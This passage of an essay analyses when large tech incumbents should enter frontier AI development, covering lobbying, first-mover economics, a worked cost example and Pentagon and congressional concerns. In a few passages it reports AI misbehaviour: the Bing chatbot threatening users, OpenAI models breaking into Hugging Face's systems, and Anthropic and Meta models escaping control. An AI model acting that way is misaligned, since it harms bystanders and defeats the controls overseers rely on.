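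But the same record makes it harder to blame entry for the lobbying. Amazon lobbied for the ban on state laws while its own models were well behind the best, so keeping a company out of frontier training does not stop it from lobbying in Washington. OpenAI, which was never an incumbent, has behaved in much the same way. In September 2026, Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. That same month, Altman called Amodei's plan for outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt it, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A company can sincerely welcome evaluators it has invited while opposing a law that would let the state send them. Anthropic, also a start-up, opposed the ban. The difference between these companies seems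 to depend more on their leaders than on their age or size.

Another participant replied to Habryka's prediction at the time, suggesting that huge companies like rules they can afford to follow and their smaller competitors can't, so Microsoft and Google might support regulation that slowed AI and secured their own position. When asked for precedents, the participant gave a list from ChatGPT that included taxi companies lobbying against ride-sharing firms and carmakers lobbying for standards that would hamper electric cars. These examples show established companies protecting themselves from a new product, so they are weak evidence that a company would accept a limit on a product it is racing to improve.

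In 2026 incumbents began to ask for limits. Hassabis, also the chief scientist of Google's parent company, published a plan for regulation in July, as did Altman and Amodei. According to Constantin's *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026), all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but they disagreed about how much power Washington should have. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) noted that leaders at Microsoft joined the calls of late November. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", which Habryka's critic had predicted. He also argued that the cost of complying would fall hardest on small companies.

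Sacks may be right about the costs, but anyone who shares Stein-Perlman's worry should not mind them much. Rules that only rich companies can afford would leave fewer developers near the frontier, whatever the motive behind them. But such rules would not keep out Apple, which can afford any audit, and they would slow the leaders only if they limited what the leaders may build.

None of the proposals had become law by early December. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's proposal. Much of the resistance came from the government rather than from companies. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not. Given the administration's position, regulation might have stalled even if Google and Microsoft had never trained a model. Habryka's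 prediction therefore came true, but no one can say how much the incumbents contributed to that outcome.

### Whether incumbents are less careful

The early chatbots are a good test of Habryka's other claim. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept it from the general public, partly because its executives thought a company of Google's standing had more to lose from false or offensive answers. Microsoft, which had less to lose in web search, launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before, with an advertisement that contained a mistake about astronomy. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. Within days of its launch, the Bing chatbot had threatened some users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife, and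 Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

Defenders of incumbents say these companies are cautious because they have reputations and revenue to protect. Google was cautious with LaMDA, but only until a rival moved. The worst behaviour came from an incumbent with a small share of the market it was attacking. Most late entrants are in that position, as Apple would be in AI.

A company's reputation gives only partial protection, as Askell and colleagues explain. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for decades has good reason to make safe products, but only if customers can tell which products are safe, and few buyers can judge a large AI model. Customers also have less reason to punish harm that falls on somebody else. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was a bystander rather than the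 customer. Concern for reputation is much better at preventing embarrassing failures that users see at once than unlikely disasters that would hurt everyone.

It is also less clear than in 2023 that an incumbent would lower the standard of safety. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta reviewed their own records and reported that their models had escaped control in similar ways, according to a letter from Senator Bernie Sanders that Mowshowitz reproduces. Of the three companies involved, Meta is an incumbent and the other two are specialists. Evan Hubinger, who leads part of Anthropic's safety research, said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. If the existing developers are this far from safe, a newcomer could do harm just by being equally unprepared and making them hurry.

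### Before the rules or after them

A company might sensibly wait until it knows what the law will require. Askell and colleagues list greater certainty about regulation among the usual advantages of entering a market late, along with better information about customers and the chance to copy the first entrant's research.

In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licence. But that same month the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. Officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan said the government was acting "with few rules or transparency". The legal publication Lawfare concluded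 in October that the result was a licensing system in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

When officials suspended Fable 5, Anthropic lost weeks of sales of its best models, while an incumbent that had stayed out of the race lost nothing unless it was a customer. But Nolan reports that officials later restricted GPT-5.6 because its abilities were similar to those that had got Anthropic's models suspended. A company that plans to stay a few months behind the frontier therefore can't count on lighter treatment, at least while officials still consider those abilities dangerous.

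Waiting also provided less certainty than one would expect from Askell and colleagues. After six months, a company watching from outside knew that the government could stop a release at short notice, but not much about when it would. Anthropic and OpenAI had at least met the officials and learned what worried them. Waiting is more useful to a company if Congress turns the arrangement into published rules than if it stays a matter of private negotiation.

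For everyone else, entry after the rules are passed looks better, provided that they are passed. A newcomer would have to pass the tests before its first release, and there would be one fewer company with a frontier business to protect while legislators were writing the law. If no law is ever passed, waiting for the rules means either never entering or eventually entering without them, perhaps when models are more dangerous.

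The kind of rule matters too. On the same day as Amodei's proposal, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Such a threshold stops the leader and lets everyone else catch up. An incumbent that had waited could reach the limit cheaply, and several companies might end up level there. That is harmless while the limit holds, but if it fails, they all resume from the same point, which is about as multipolar as the race could get. A mandatory delay between models, applied to every developer, would not bring them level in this way.

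### Staying out for good

Everything so far assumes that an incumbent has to enter eventually. Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, disputed this kind of assumption in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), pointing out that people leave most possible technologies alone, including some that would be very valuable. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, for example, even though no explicit agreement forbids it everywhere. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to develop it as a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If the demand for penicillin didn't lead to a serious attempt to develop it for eleven years, the demand for a seventh or eighth frontier AI developer may not make entry inevitable either.

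Grace also thought that people imagine coordination as grander than it needs to be. She wrote that the whole world manages not to eat sand because almost nobody would gain from eating it. Apple is in a somewhat similar position. Its shareholders have liked its restraint, and it can license models from Google, so it has stayed out of frontier training without needing an agreement with other companies or trust in them. This restraint lasts only as long as Apple has the licence and its investors approve.

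The overhang argument applies here too, because a company kept out today may enter later with more money and less time. Stein-Perlman accepted part of this, noting that if companies can increase their computing power very quickly, more of them become serious contenders in the final stretch, so the race may in effect have more competitors than it seems to. By that reasoning, a rich company that could enter within a year already makes the leaders a little nervous, and staying out removes it from the race only if rivals believe it will stay out. Apple's buybacks help somewhat, since the company can't spend the same money on chips, but next year's profits will replace that money.

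A late entrant can also avoid adding to the number of developers by buying one, as SpaceX did with xAI. The purchase did not change the number of companies to bring into an agreement, and Elon Musk was still the person to persuade. But it gave xAI a richer parent, so it did not address the worry about speed.

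## What the company itself gains by going early or by waiting

Apple's directors answer to its shareholders, who mostly want to know whether a frontier model would earn more than it cost. Economists were studying when companies should enter new markets long before frontier AI existed, and they have found that going first brings a smaller reward than many executives assume.

### What going first is worth

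In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools taught that a company that opened a market would usually keep it. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) questioned this and listed the advantages of entering later. A latecomer can copy what the pioneer paid to discover, and by the time it enters, the pioneer has shown which technology works and what customers want. The technology may also change and give latecomers an opening while the pioneer is slow to adapt.

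In *First mover advantage*, a 2010 encyclopedia entry, Lieberman wrote that a pioneer can defend its position only if it can keep its technology to itself, buy up scarce resources before others do, make it hard for customers to switch, or sell something that becomes more valuable as more people use it (a network effect).

Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. The technology spreads quickly. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier, according to *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Lieberman thought that buying up resources seldom gives a large advantage in practice. Computing capacity may be an exception while even Google runs short of it. Switching is easy for a business that reaches models through a service such as Bedrock, but harder for a person whose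 assistant remembers years of conversations. Unlike a social network, a chatbot doesn't become more useful because a user's friends use it, although its developer can learn from their use.

Pioneers in other industries have a mixed record at best, as UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* recounts. In 1993, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied company histories and found that nearly half of market pioneers had failed. Other researchers had overlooked the failures and counted successful followers as pioneers, which made going first look better than it was. In 2003, William Boulding and Markus Christen found that being first reduced long-term profits on average. European mobile networks may be the closest parallel to AI, where developers release a new generation of models every few months. Jaime Gomez and two colleagues found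 that the companies that pioneered 2G lost their advantages in market share and profit when 3G arrived.

None of this proves that going first harms a company, because pioneers differ from followers in other ways, and Lieberman doubts that researchers can fully separate the effects of those differences from the effects of timing. He cautiously advises start-ups to go first, since they can't match a giant's resources later, and giants to follow quickly once a pioneer has paid to create the market. He thinks companies probably shouldn't aim to be late followers. His advice suits Microsoft better than Apple, but he doesn't specify how many months separate a fast follower from a late one.

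### Old profits can delay entry or hasten it

An incumbent also has an existing business that AI might damage. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year from web search, and an AI assistant that replaced search would earn $110 billion a year if only one company sold it. If nobody else can build the assistant, the company gains only $10 billion a year by building it, because it loses its search earnings. A start-up that was the only seller would gain the whole $110 billion.

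The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a secure monopolist has less reason to innovate than a company in a competitive market. Economists call this the replacement effect, as Clement explains in *What spurs innovation?* (2008). It may be another reason Google was slow to release a chatbot, besides caution about its reputation.

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could adopt the invention, an assumption Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped in 1982. Suppose that if a start-up builds the assistant first, the search company's profit falls to $40 billion and the start-up earns $50 billion. Building it first is now worth $70 billion a year to the search company (110 − 40) but only $50 billion to the start-up. The search company gains more because competition would shrink the two companies' combined profit from $110 billion to $90 billion. It should therefore be willing to outbid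 the start-up for the invention, even if it then never uses it.

Other economists soon found limits to this result. Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1984) showed that when nobody can be sure of succeeding, the incumbent invests less than its challenger. The incumbent keeps earning its old profits until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry. Salant's *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982) pointed out that Gilbert and Newbery had assumed that patent holders can't sell their rights. If they can, a start-up that is better at research wins the race, and the incumbent can buy the rights from it. Apple's arrangement with Google is a little like this, although Google is not a start-up.

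The larger difficulty in applying Gilbert and Newbery to AI is that no company can buy exclusive control of the invention. Google's researchers published the transformer, and OpenAI built a business on it. So in the example, the start-up's assistant will exist whatever the search company does. If building its own assistant would leave the search company with $60 billion a year instead of $40 billion, entry is worth $20 billion a year. That is more than the $10 billion in Arrow's case but much less than the $70 billion it would gain by keeping the start-up out. An incumbent in this position should enter, but it shouldn't pay as much as a monopoly would be worth.

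Switching to a new product can also be costly. Clement describes work by Thomas Holmes, David Levine and James Schmitz, who added what they called "switchover disruptions" to the earlier theories. When Boeing changed how it assembled its 787 aircraft, for example, it had to delay deliveries and lost sales it could have made with the old method. Such delays hurt a monopolist most because it earns the most on each lost sale. The three economists found that Gilbert and Newbery's result still holds when disruptions are small but not when they are large. A search company that replaces its page of links and advertisements with a written answer risks a large disruption, at least until it learns how to sell advertising beside the answer.

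### Buying from a competitor

An incumbent can buy access to a model instead of building one, but the seller may also be a rival. *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models* (NBC San Diego, 2025) reports that by April 2025 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI and put its models into Bing, Windows and other products. It also reports that Microsoft added OpenAI to its list of competitors in July 2024, and that OpenAI later began working with Oracle, a rival cloud company, on a $500 billion data-centre project. Suleyman said it was "absolutely mission-critical" that Microsoft become self-sufficient in AI in the long term, though he expected the partnership to last until at least 2030.

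A supplier in OpenAI's position can raise its price once the buyer's products depend on its models, or keep the best features for itself. ChatGPT could remember facts about its users before Microsoft's Copilot could, and it offered a reasoning model some weeks earlier than Copilot did. Delays of a few weeks are tolerable, but a sudden withdrawal, like that of Anthropic's best models in June 2026, would be worse.

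How much this matters depends on whether the buyer needs the very best model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and in September 2026 Epoch AI put the yearly fall at about 13-fold. A company that needs only a fixed level of ability therefore has cheaper options every year, often from several sellers. A company whose customers expect the newest model may have only two or three possible suppliers. Even then, having a somewhat worse model of its own limits what those suppliers can charge, so building one can be worthwhile even if the company hopes not to use it.

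### What a company learns by waiting

The usual textbook rule is to invest if a project's expected earnings, adjusted for the time it takes to receive them, exceed its cost. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives an example where this rule fails. A company can build a factory for $800, and the factory will make one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

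If the company builds the factory now, it spends $800 for expected earnings worth $1,100, a gain of $300. By the textbook rule it should go ahead. But it could also wait a year and build only if the price rises. If the price does rise, the factory would be worth $1,650 next year, for a gain of $850. Since the chance of a rise is one half, the expected gain from waiting is half of $850, or $386 after discounting by a year's interest. Waiting is worth $86 more than building now because the company can avoid building a factory it would regret.

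This extra amount is the option value of delay. But if the factory cost less than $642, the earnings lost in the first year would outweigh it and the company should build at once. Pindyck later developed the theory with Avinash Dixit in a textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*. An earlier paper by Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), found that under ordinary assumptions a company may do best to wait until a project is worth twice its cost.

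Waiting has option value only if the company can't get its money back after investing. It can't recover what it spends on a training run, but it may recover some of what it spends on chips. Pindyck gave computers as an example of equipment that resells for well below its purchase price, but AI chips are so scarce in 2026 that a cloud company could probably rent out any it didn't need. Amazon, Microsoft and Google therefore risk less by entering early than Apple would, because they already have customers for spare capacity.

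Waiting also lets a company imitate. A pioneer has to pay for experiments that fail, and a follower can skip many of these just by knowing which approach worked. It can save even more through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early language model distilled from one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and needed 3% of the computing power used to train BERT. The 3% excludes the training of BERT itself, which somebody had already done. A company that refuses to distil, as Suleyman says Microsoft does, gives up the largest of these savings.

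### Suleyman's case for staying behind

In the same April 2025 interview, Suleyman said that Microsoft planned to build models "three or six months behind" the best, an "off-frontier" strategy that he described as playing "a very tight second". He argued that being first was very expensive and that it would be cheaper to "give a specific answer" once others had gone first. He also saw no sense in duplicating work that OpenAI was already doing. A company that waited could also concentrate on the uses that mattered to its customers.

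This strategy combines imitation with falling costs, and it fits Lieberman's advice to giants quite well. But Microsoft could stay behind the frontier without losing much because it had a licence to OpenAI's models, so customers who wanted the newest abilities could get them through Copilot. Waiting was therefore least harmful while Microsoft still had the dependence on OpenAI that Suleyman wanted to end. An incumbent without such a licence would have to make its customers wait too.

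### A worked example

How long a company should wait depends on how fast training costs fall and how much profit it loses in the meantime. Anson Ho reviewed estimates for training in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). One widely used estimate, which he helped produce in 2024, is that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates of progress in AI software, both between threefold and fourfold a year. The falling price of using a model is no guide to training costs, because it measures the cost of running an already trained model.

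Suppose training a model of a certain ability costs $3 billion today, and that this cost falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose also that the company loses $100 million in profit for every month it lacks the model. If the company waits *m* months, its total cost in millions of dollars is 3,000 × 3^(−*m*/12) + 100*m*.

| Months of waiting | Training cost | Profit lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
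| 0 | $3,000 million | $0 | $3,000 million |
| 3 | $2,280 million | $300 million | $2,580 million |
| 6 | $1,730 million | $600 million | $2,330 million |
| 11 | $1,100 million | $1,100 million | $2,200 million |
| 18 | $580 million | $1,800 million | $2,380 million |
| 24 | $330 million | $2,400 million | $2,730 million |

A threefold yearly fall in training costs is about 9.2% a month. At first, a month's delay saves roughly $275 million and costs $100 million, so the company should wait. The saving shrinks as training gets cheaper. After about 11 months it equals the $100 million cost of another month's delay, so that is the best time to start. The exact month matters little, since starting anywhere between eight and 14 months costs at most $50 million more than starting at the best time.

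If waiting costs the company more than $275 million a month, it should start immediately. Suleyman's delay of three to six months is best if the cost is between about $160 million and $210 million a month. By this reasoning, an incumbent should wait longer if it has a good licence, because the licence reduces the monthly cost of waiting.

The rate is very uncertain. Ho's best guess in 2026 was a factor of ten a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between two and 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about the dangers of AI, gives a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That estimate is for later models that reach an ability others already have, which is the follower's situation. Yet the best date in the example changes little, from nine and a half months if costs halve each year to nine months if they fall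 tenfold and seven if they fall 60-fold. This is because a company has little to wait for when costs fall slowly, and when they fall fast the model soon becomes cheap enough to build. The benefit of waiting changes more, from about $0.3 billion at a factor of two to $0.8 billion at three and $1.6 billion at ten.

These rates also measure computing power, which is only part of a budget. According to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, the company spent about $43,000 on the computing to train GPT-2 in 2019, and he could beat that model's score in early 2026 for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year, though GPT-2 is tiny by present standards. Researchers' salaries don't fall nearly this fast, so a real project would get cheaper more slowly.

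A more serious limitation is that the example holds the model's ability fixed. After waiting 11 months, the company would have a model that was on the frontier when it made its plan but had since fallen well behind. Staying at the frontier gets more expensive each year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its growth at fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Some of that money pays for serving customers, but a company whose customers insist on the best model can't expect its bill to shrink while it waits. The example therefore supports Suleyman's plan to stay behind much better than it supports a plan to join the leaders later.

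### Adding a rival

Now suppose a rival faces the same costs, and whoever starts first gains an extra $300 million over the life of the product because some customers stay with the first model they try. If the rival has a 5% chance of starting in any given month, the company should start after nine and a half months instead of 11. Even if that chance is 20%, the company should still wait about seven months.

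A rival that makes the same calculation has a much larger effect. If it plans to start in month 11, the company gains by starting a little sooner, the rival then gains by starting sooner still, and so on. They stop moving their dates forward only when starting first costs $300 million more than waiting for the best date, which equals the whole prize. In the example, that happens just before the end of the fourth month. If the prize were $800 million, the first company would start today and gain nothing from it overall.

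Pre-emption by a competitor can destroy the option value of delay. Pindyck noted that a company may be unable to wait if it expects a competitor to enter a market with room for only one. Hsu and Lambrecht, in *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information*, studied an incumbent that doesn't know how much its challenger would have to spend. They found that even a small probability of losing the race gives the incumbent a reason to invest at its break-even point. Incumbents in AI know little about one another's unreleased models, so they may rush to beat a rival that is not close. But there is little reason to race if the first mover gains very little, which the history of other industries suggests is common.

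### Releasing early and entering early

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applied the same idea to when companies release their models. Two companies start development at the same time. Their models improve with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and better models do less harm. The first to release takes the larger share of the market.

In Qi's numerical example, the first company to release a model gets 70% of the market. Competition leads to a release at time 0.38 (in arbitrary units), when the model has reached about 32% of its possible quality. The best release time for society is 2.64, when the model would have reached 93%. Companies release so early because, at 0.38, getting 70% of the market with a poor model is worth about as much as getting 30% later with a good one. More competitors make the release even earlier.

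A company with no rival would release at 2.40, even if it cared nothing about harm to others. So in this example the race, rather than indifference to safety, causes nearly all of the damage. That result depends heavily on Qi's assumption that further development makes a model safer. If development also makes models more capable of doing damage, which is the main worry about frontier AI, a lone company that waited until 2.40 could release a more dangerous model.

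Qi's conclusion that both companies release at 0.38 also has a problem. Under the paper's formula, a company that did so and split the market equally would earn about 0.15, but it could earn 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 and accepting the smaller share. It makes more sense for one company to release early and the other late. Qi reaches that result only for companies of unequal speed, where the faster one rushes and the slower one can take its time, or gives up if it is too slow. Releasing second can therefore make sense even when going first brings a large advantage.

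Deciding when to enter is different from deciding when to release, and Qi's model covers only the release decision because both companies start at time zero. A company can enter early and release late, as Google did with LaMDA, or enter late and rush its first product out. A company that delays a release keeps working on its model and can test it for longer, while a company that delays entry saves money and learns from others but has no model to improve. For a given release date, an early entrant has more time to prepare, so the finding that companies release too soon is not in itself a reason to enter later.

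### Spending to protect an existing business

Some critics think that incumbents spend on AI chiefly to protect their existing monopolies. Their argument starts from a threat like the one Charles Ferguson described in a 2025 article. Ferguson wrote that AI was undermining the core businesses of Google, Microsoft and Apple, and that chatbots were already far better than Google's way of searching. The economist DeLong (2025) quotes the article at length in *Monopoly Profits, AI Arms Races, & the Mirage of Silicon Valley*. He thought it very unlikely that new companies would displace the giants, though he expected users to gain a great deal.

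If the critics are right, investors are wrong to judge spending on AI by revenue from AI, because much of the return is existing profit that the company avoids losing. Even a slight threat to that profit can justify a lot of spending. Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $8.7 billion a month. If lacking a good model cost it just over 3% of that, the loss would exceed the $275 million a month at which the company in the worked example should stop waiting. Incumbents with large, exposed businesses should therefore enter early even if they expect to make nothing from AI itself.

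Meta's behaviour fits this account best. For years it let anyone download its Llama models, which brought in little money directly. Qi considers this sensible for a company that is behind but has other valuable businesses, because free models make it harder for the leader to lock in customers. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could gain from cheap AI without selling any.

Defence explains Amazon's spending less well. Chatbots threaten its shop less directly than they threaten Google's search engine, and cloud customers pay for much of what it builds. Its spending, like part of Microsoft's, looks more like that of an ordinary growing business. Defence seems to be a large part of the motive at Google and Meta, but it is probably too strong to say that the group as a whole is spending chiefly to defend itself.

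Apple has less business at risk for now, since people can use other companies' assistants on an iPhone. That could change if an AI developer began selling a device that replaced the phone. Apple would then lose far more with each month it lacked a good model of its own, and it would still need years to build the data centres to train one.

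## National security reasons for wanting large companies in early

A government that wants its country to lead in AI has less reason to be patient than Apple's shareholders, who can wait to see whether anyone builds a device that threatens the iPhone. The government doesn't train frontier models itself, and private companies own most of the chips and employ most of the experienced engineers. The essay *Are you really in a race?* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US economic output in its peak year. The same share today would be about $125 billion. The four largest corporate spenders on AI together plan to spend almost six times that in 2026, although not all of it is for AI.

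Officials who want capable AI for the armed forces need companies to build it, and they would like several so that they don't depend on any one of them. They also want those companies in place before a crisis, because data centres take years to build. Many of these officials believe that China will not wait, which is the reason Scott Bessent gave in September for rejecting a pause.

### Google and Project Maven

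The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to build software that could pick out vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, because its analysts had far more footage than they could watch. Google supplied some of the software. After its role became public in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

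Maven continued without Google. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, took over much of the work, and its Maven Smart System now helps commanders find and choose targets. Google gradually returned to defence, winning a share of a new cloud contract in December 2022. In February 2025 it dropped the ban on weapons work from its principles, and Demis Hassabis and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI. That July the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025).

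The episode supports the case for early entry less than it seems to. The Pentagon's problem was that many Google staff objected to the work, not that Google had started late, since it was already a leader in AI in 2018. The Pentagon also seems to have replaced Google without much trouble, because several companies could build software that recognised a truck in a video. By 2026, however, the Pentagon depended on a kind of model that very few companies could build.

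### Replacing Anthropic

That model was Anthropic's Claude, which the military used in Maven and other classified systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). He said that model might have fallen behind the frontier even without a dispute.

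The dispute was about contract terms. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, and on 26 February the company refused to drop them. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. These dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

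On 25 September the court upheld the decision by two votes to one. The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that it was a security risk to keep Claude in Pentagon systems or in contractors' work on them. A federal court in California had already ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to do so. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive.

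Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). On 10 September, eight days after the 180-day limit, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved. Maven's users had switched months earlier, and he said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

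This is good evidence for wanting several suppliers. The Pentagon replaced its main model in about six months, which it could not have done if nobody else had been near the frontier. But the Pentagon had fewer choices than the list of eight implies. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX build models that compete with Claude, whereas Amazon and Oracle mainly host other companies' models and Nvidia mainly sells chips. Nor did the Pentagon need its suppliers to be incumbents, since the two replacements that Michael named for Maven came from OpenAI and xAI, which both began as start-ups.

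Having substitutes also let the Pentagon punish a supplier for insisting on limits. If Claude had been the only model available, the Pentagon would have had to accept Anthropic's terms or go without. People who think such decisions belong to the government will see this as another benefit of early entry, while those who valued Anthropic's limits will see it as a drawback, because each new supplier makes it easier for the government to replace the one that refuses.

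The dispute gives incumbents a reason to own a model instead of licensing one, because a contractor that had built military products on Claude had to rebuild them. It also gives them a reason to hold back, because Anthropic was early to classified work and the government then blacklisted it. More suppliers may not help the armed forces much if the military's own systems are the bottleneck. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do the work of four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the AI to an inbox.

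### The House report on Chinese models

The Pentagon wants more companies at the frontier. Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, are more worried about the cheaper models a few months behind the frontier. On 20 November they published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

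The chairs compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argue in the report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also published, that AI models will be harder to remove because companies can adapt them, rename them and pass them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

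Airbnb, for instance, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help with about 80,000 of its exchanges with guests and hosts each day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). Because switching can be this slow, an American company that offers a cheap open model now can compete for customers who have not yet built much on a Chinese one, while a company that waits until 2029 must persuade them to rebuild their software. Alibaba is an incumbent that entered early, in 2023.

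The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, and the chairs accept that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. A model that a company has already downloaded also keeps working, whatever Beijing decides. But companies do depend on Chinese developers for future versions. Some new licences require large users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Such a change could disrupt an unprepared company for six months, but the company would not have to replace equipment on cell towers.

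The chairs also say that the United States has no open-weight alternative at the price and performance that businesses want. Their recommendations include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). None of this requires another company at the frontier. An incumbent with an off-frontier strategy could fill the gap if it let customers download its models. In July, 32 companies and industry groups, including Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, argued that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem rather than a single frontier model (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). Nvidia would gain from an open ecosystem because anyone who runs an open model needs chips.

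The report's more alarming evidence concerns hacking. In September an American developer found that the newest open model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US export restrictions, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. The chairs conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in such areas.

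A five-month lag is not much shorter than a six-month one, though. Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks. The bigger change is that a model five months behind can now do serious damage, and users can strip out its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American lead still gives defenders several months to repair their systems before everyone has the same tools. An extra American developer would help only if it lengthened that period.

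### Whether the countries are racing

The philosopher Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that racing to AGI is not in any country's own interest. They say supporters of racing underestimate the dangers, including nuclear instability, and overestimate the prize, because the winner may not be able to dominate the losers. They think international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrents, could bring most of the same benefits with much less risk.

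The history of the atomic bomb gives this argument some support. In August 1939 the physicists Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to pursue a bomb, for fear that Germany would build one first. But Germany decided against a full programme in June 1942, six months before American scientists achieved the first nuclear chain reaction, according to *Are you really in a race?*. The United States went on racing without a serious competitor, which the essay suggests may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. The American project also helped a later competitor, the Soviet Union, which had no serious bomb programme during the war but tested a bomb in 1949 with a great deal of help from its spies in the project.

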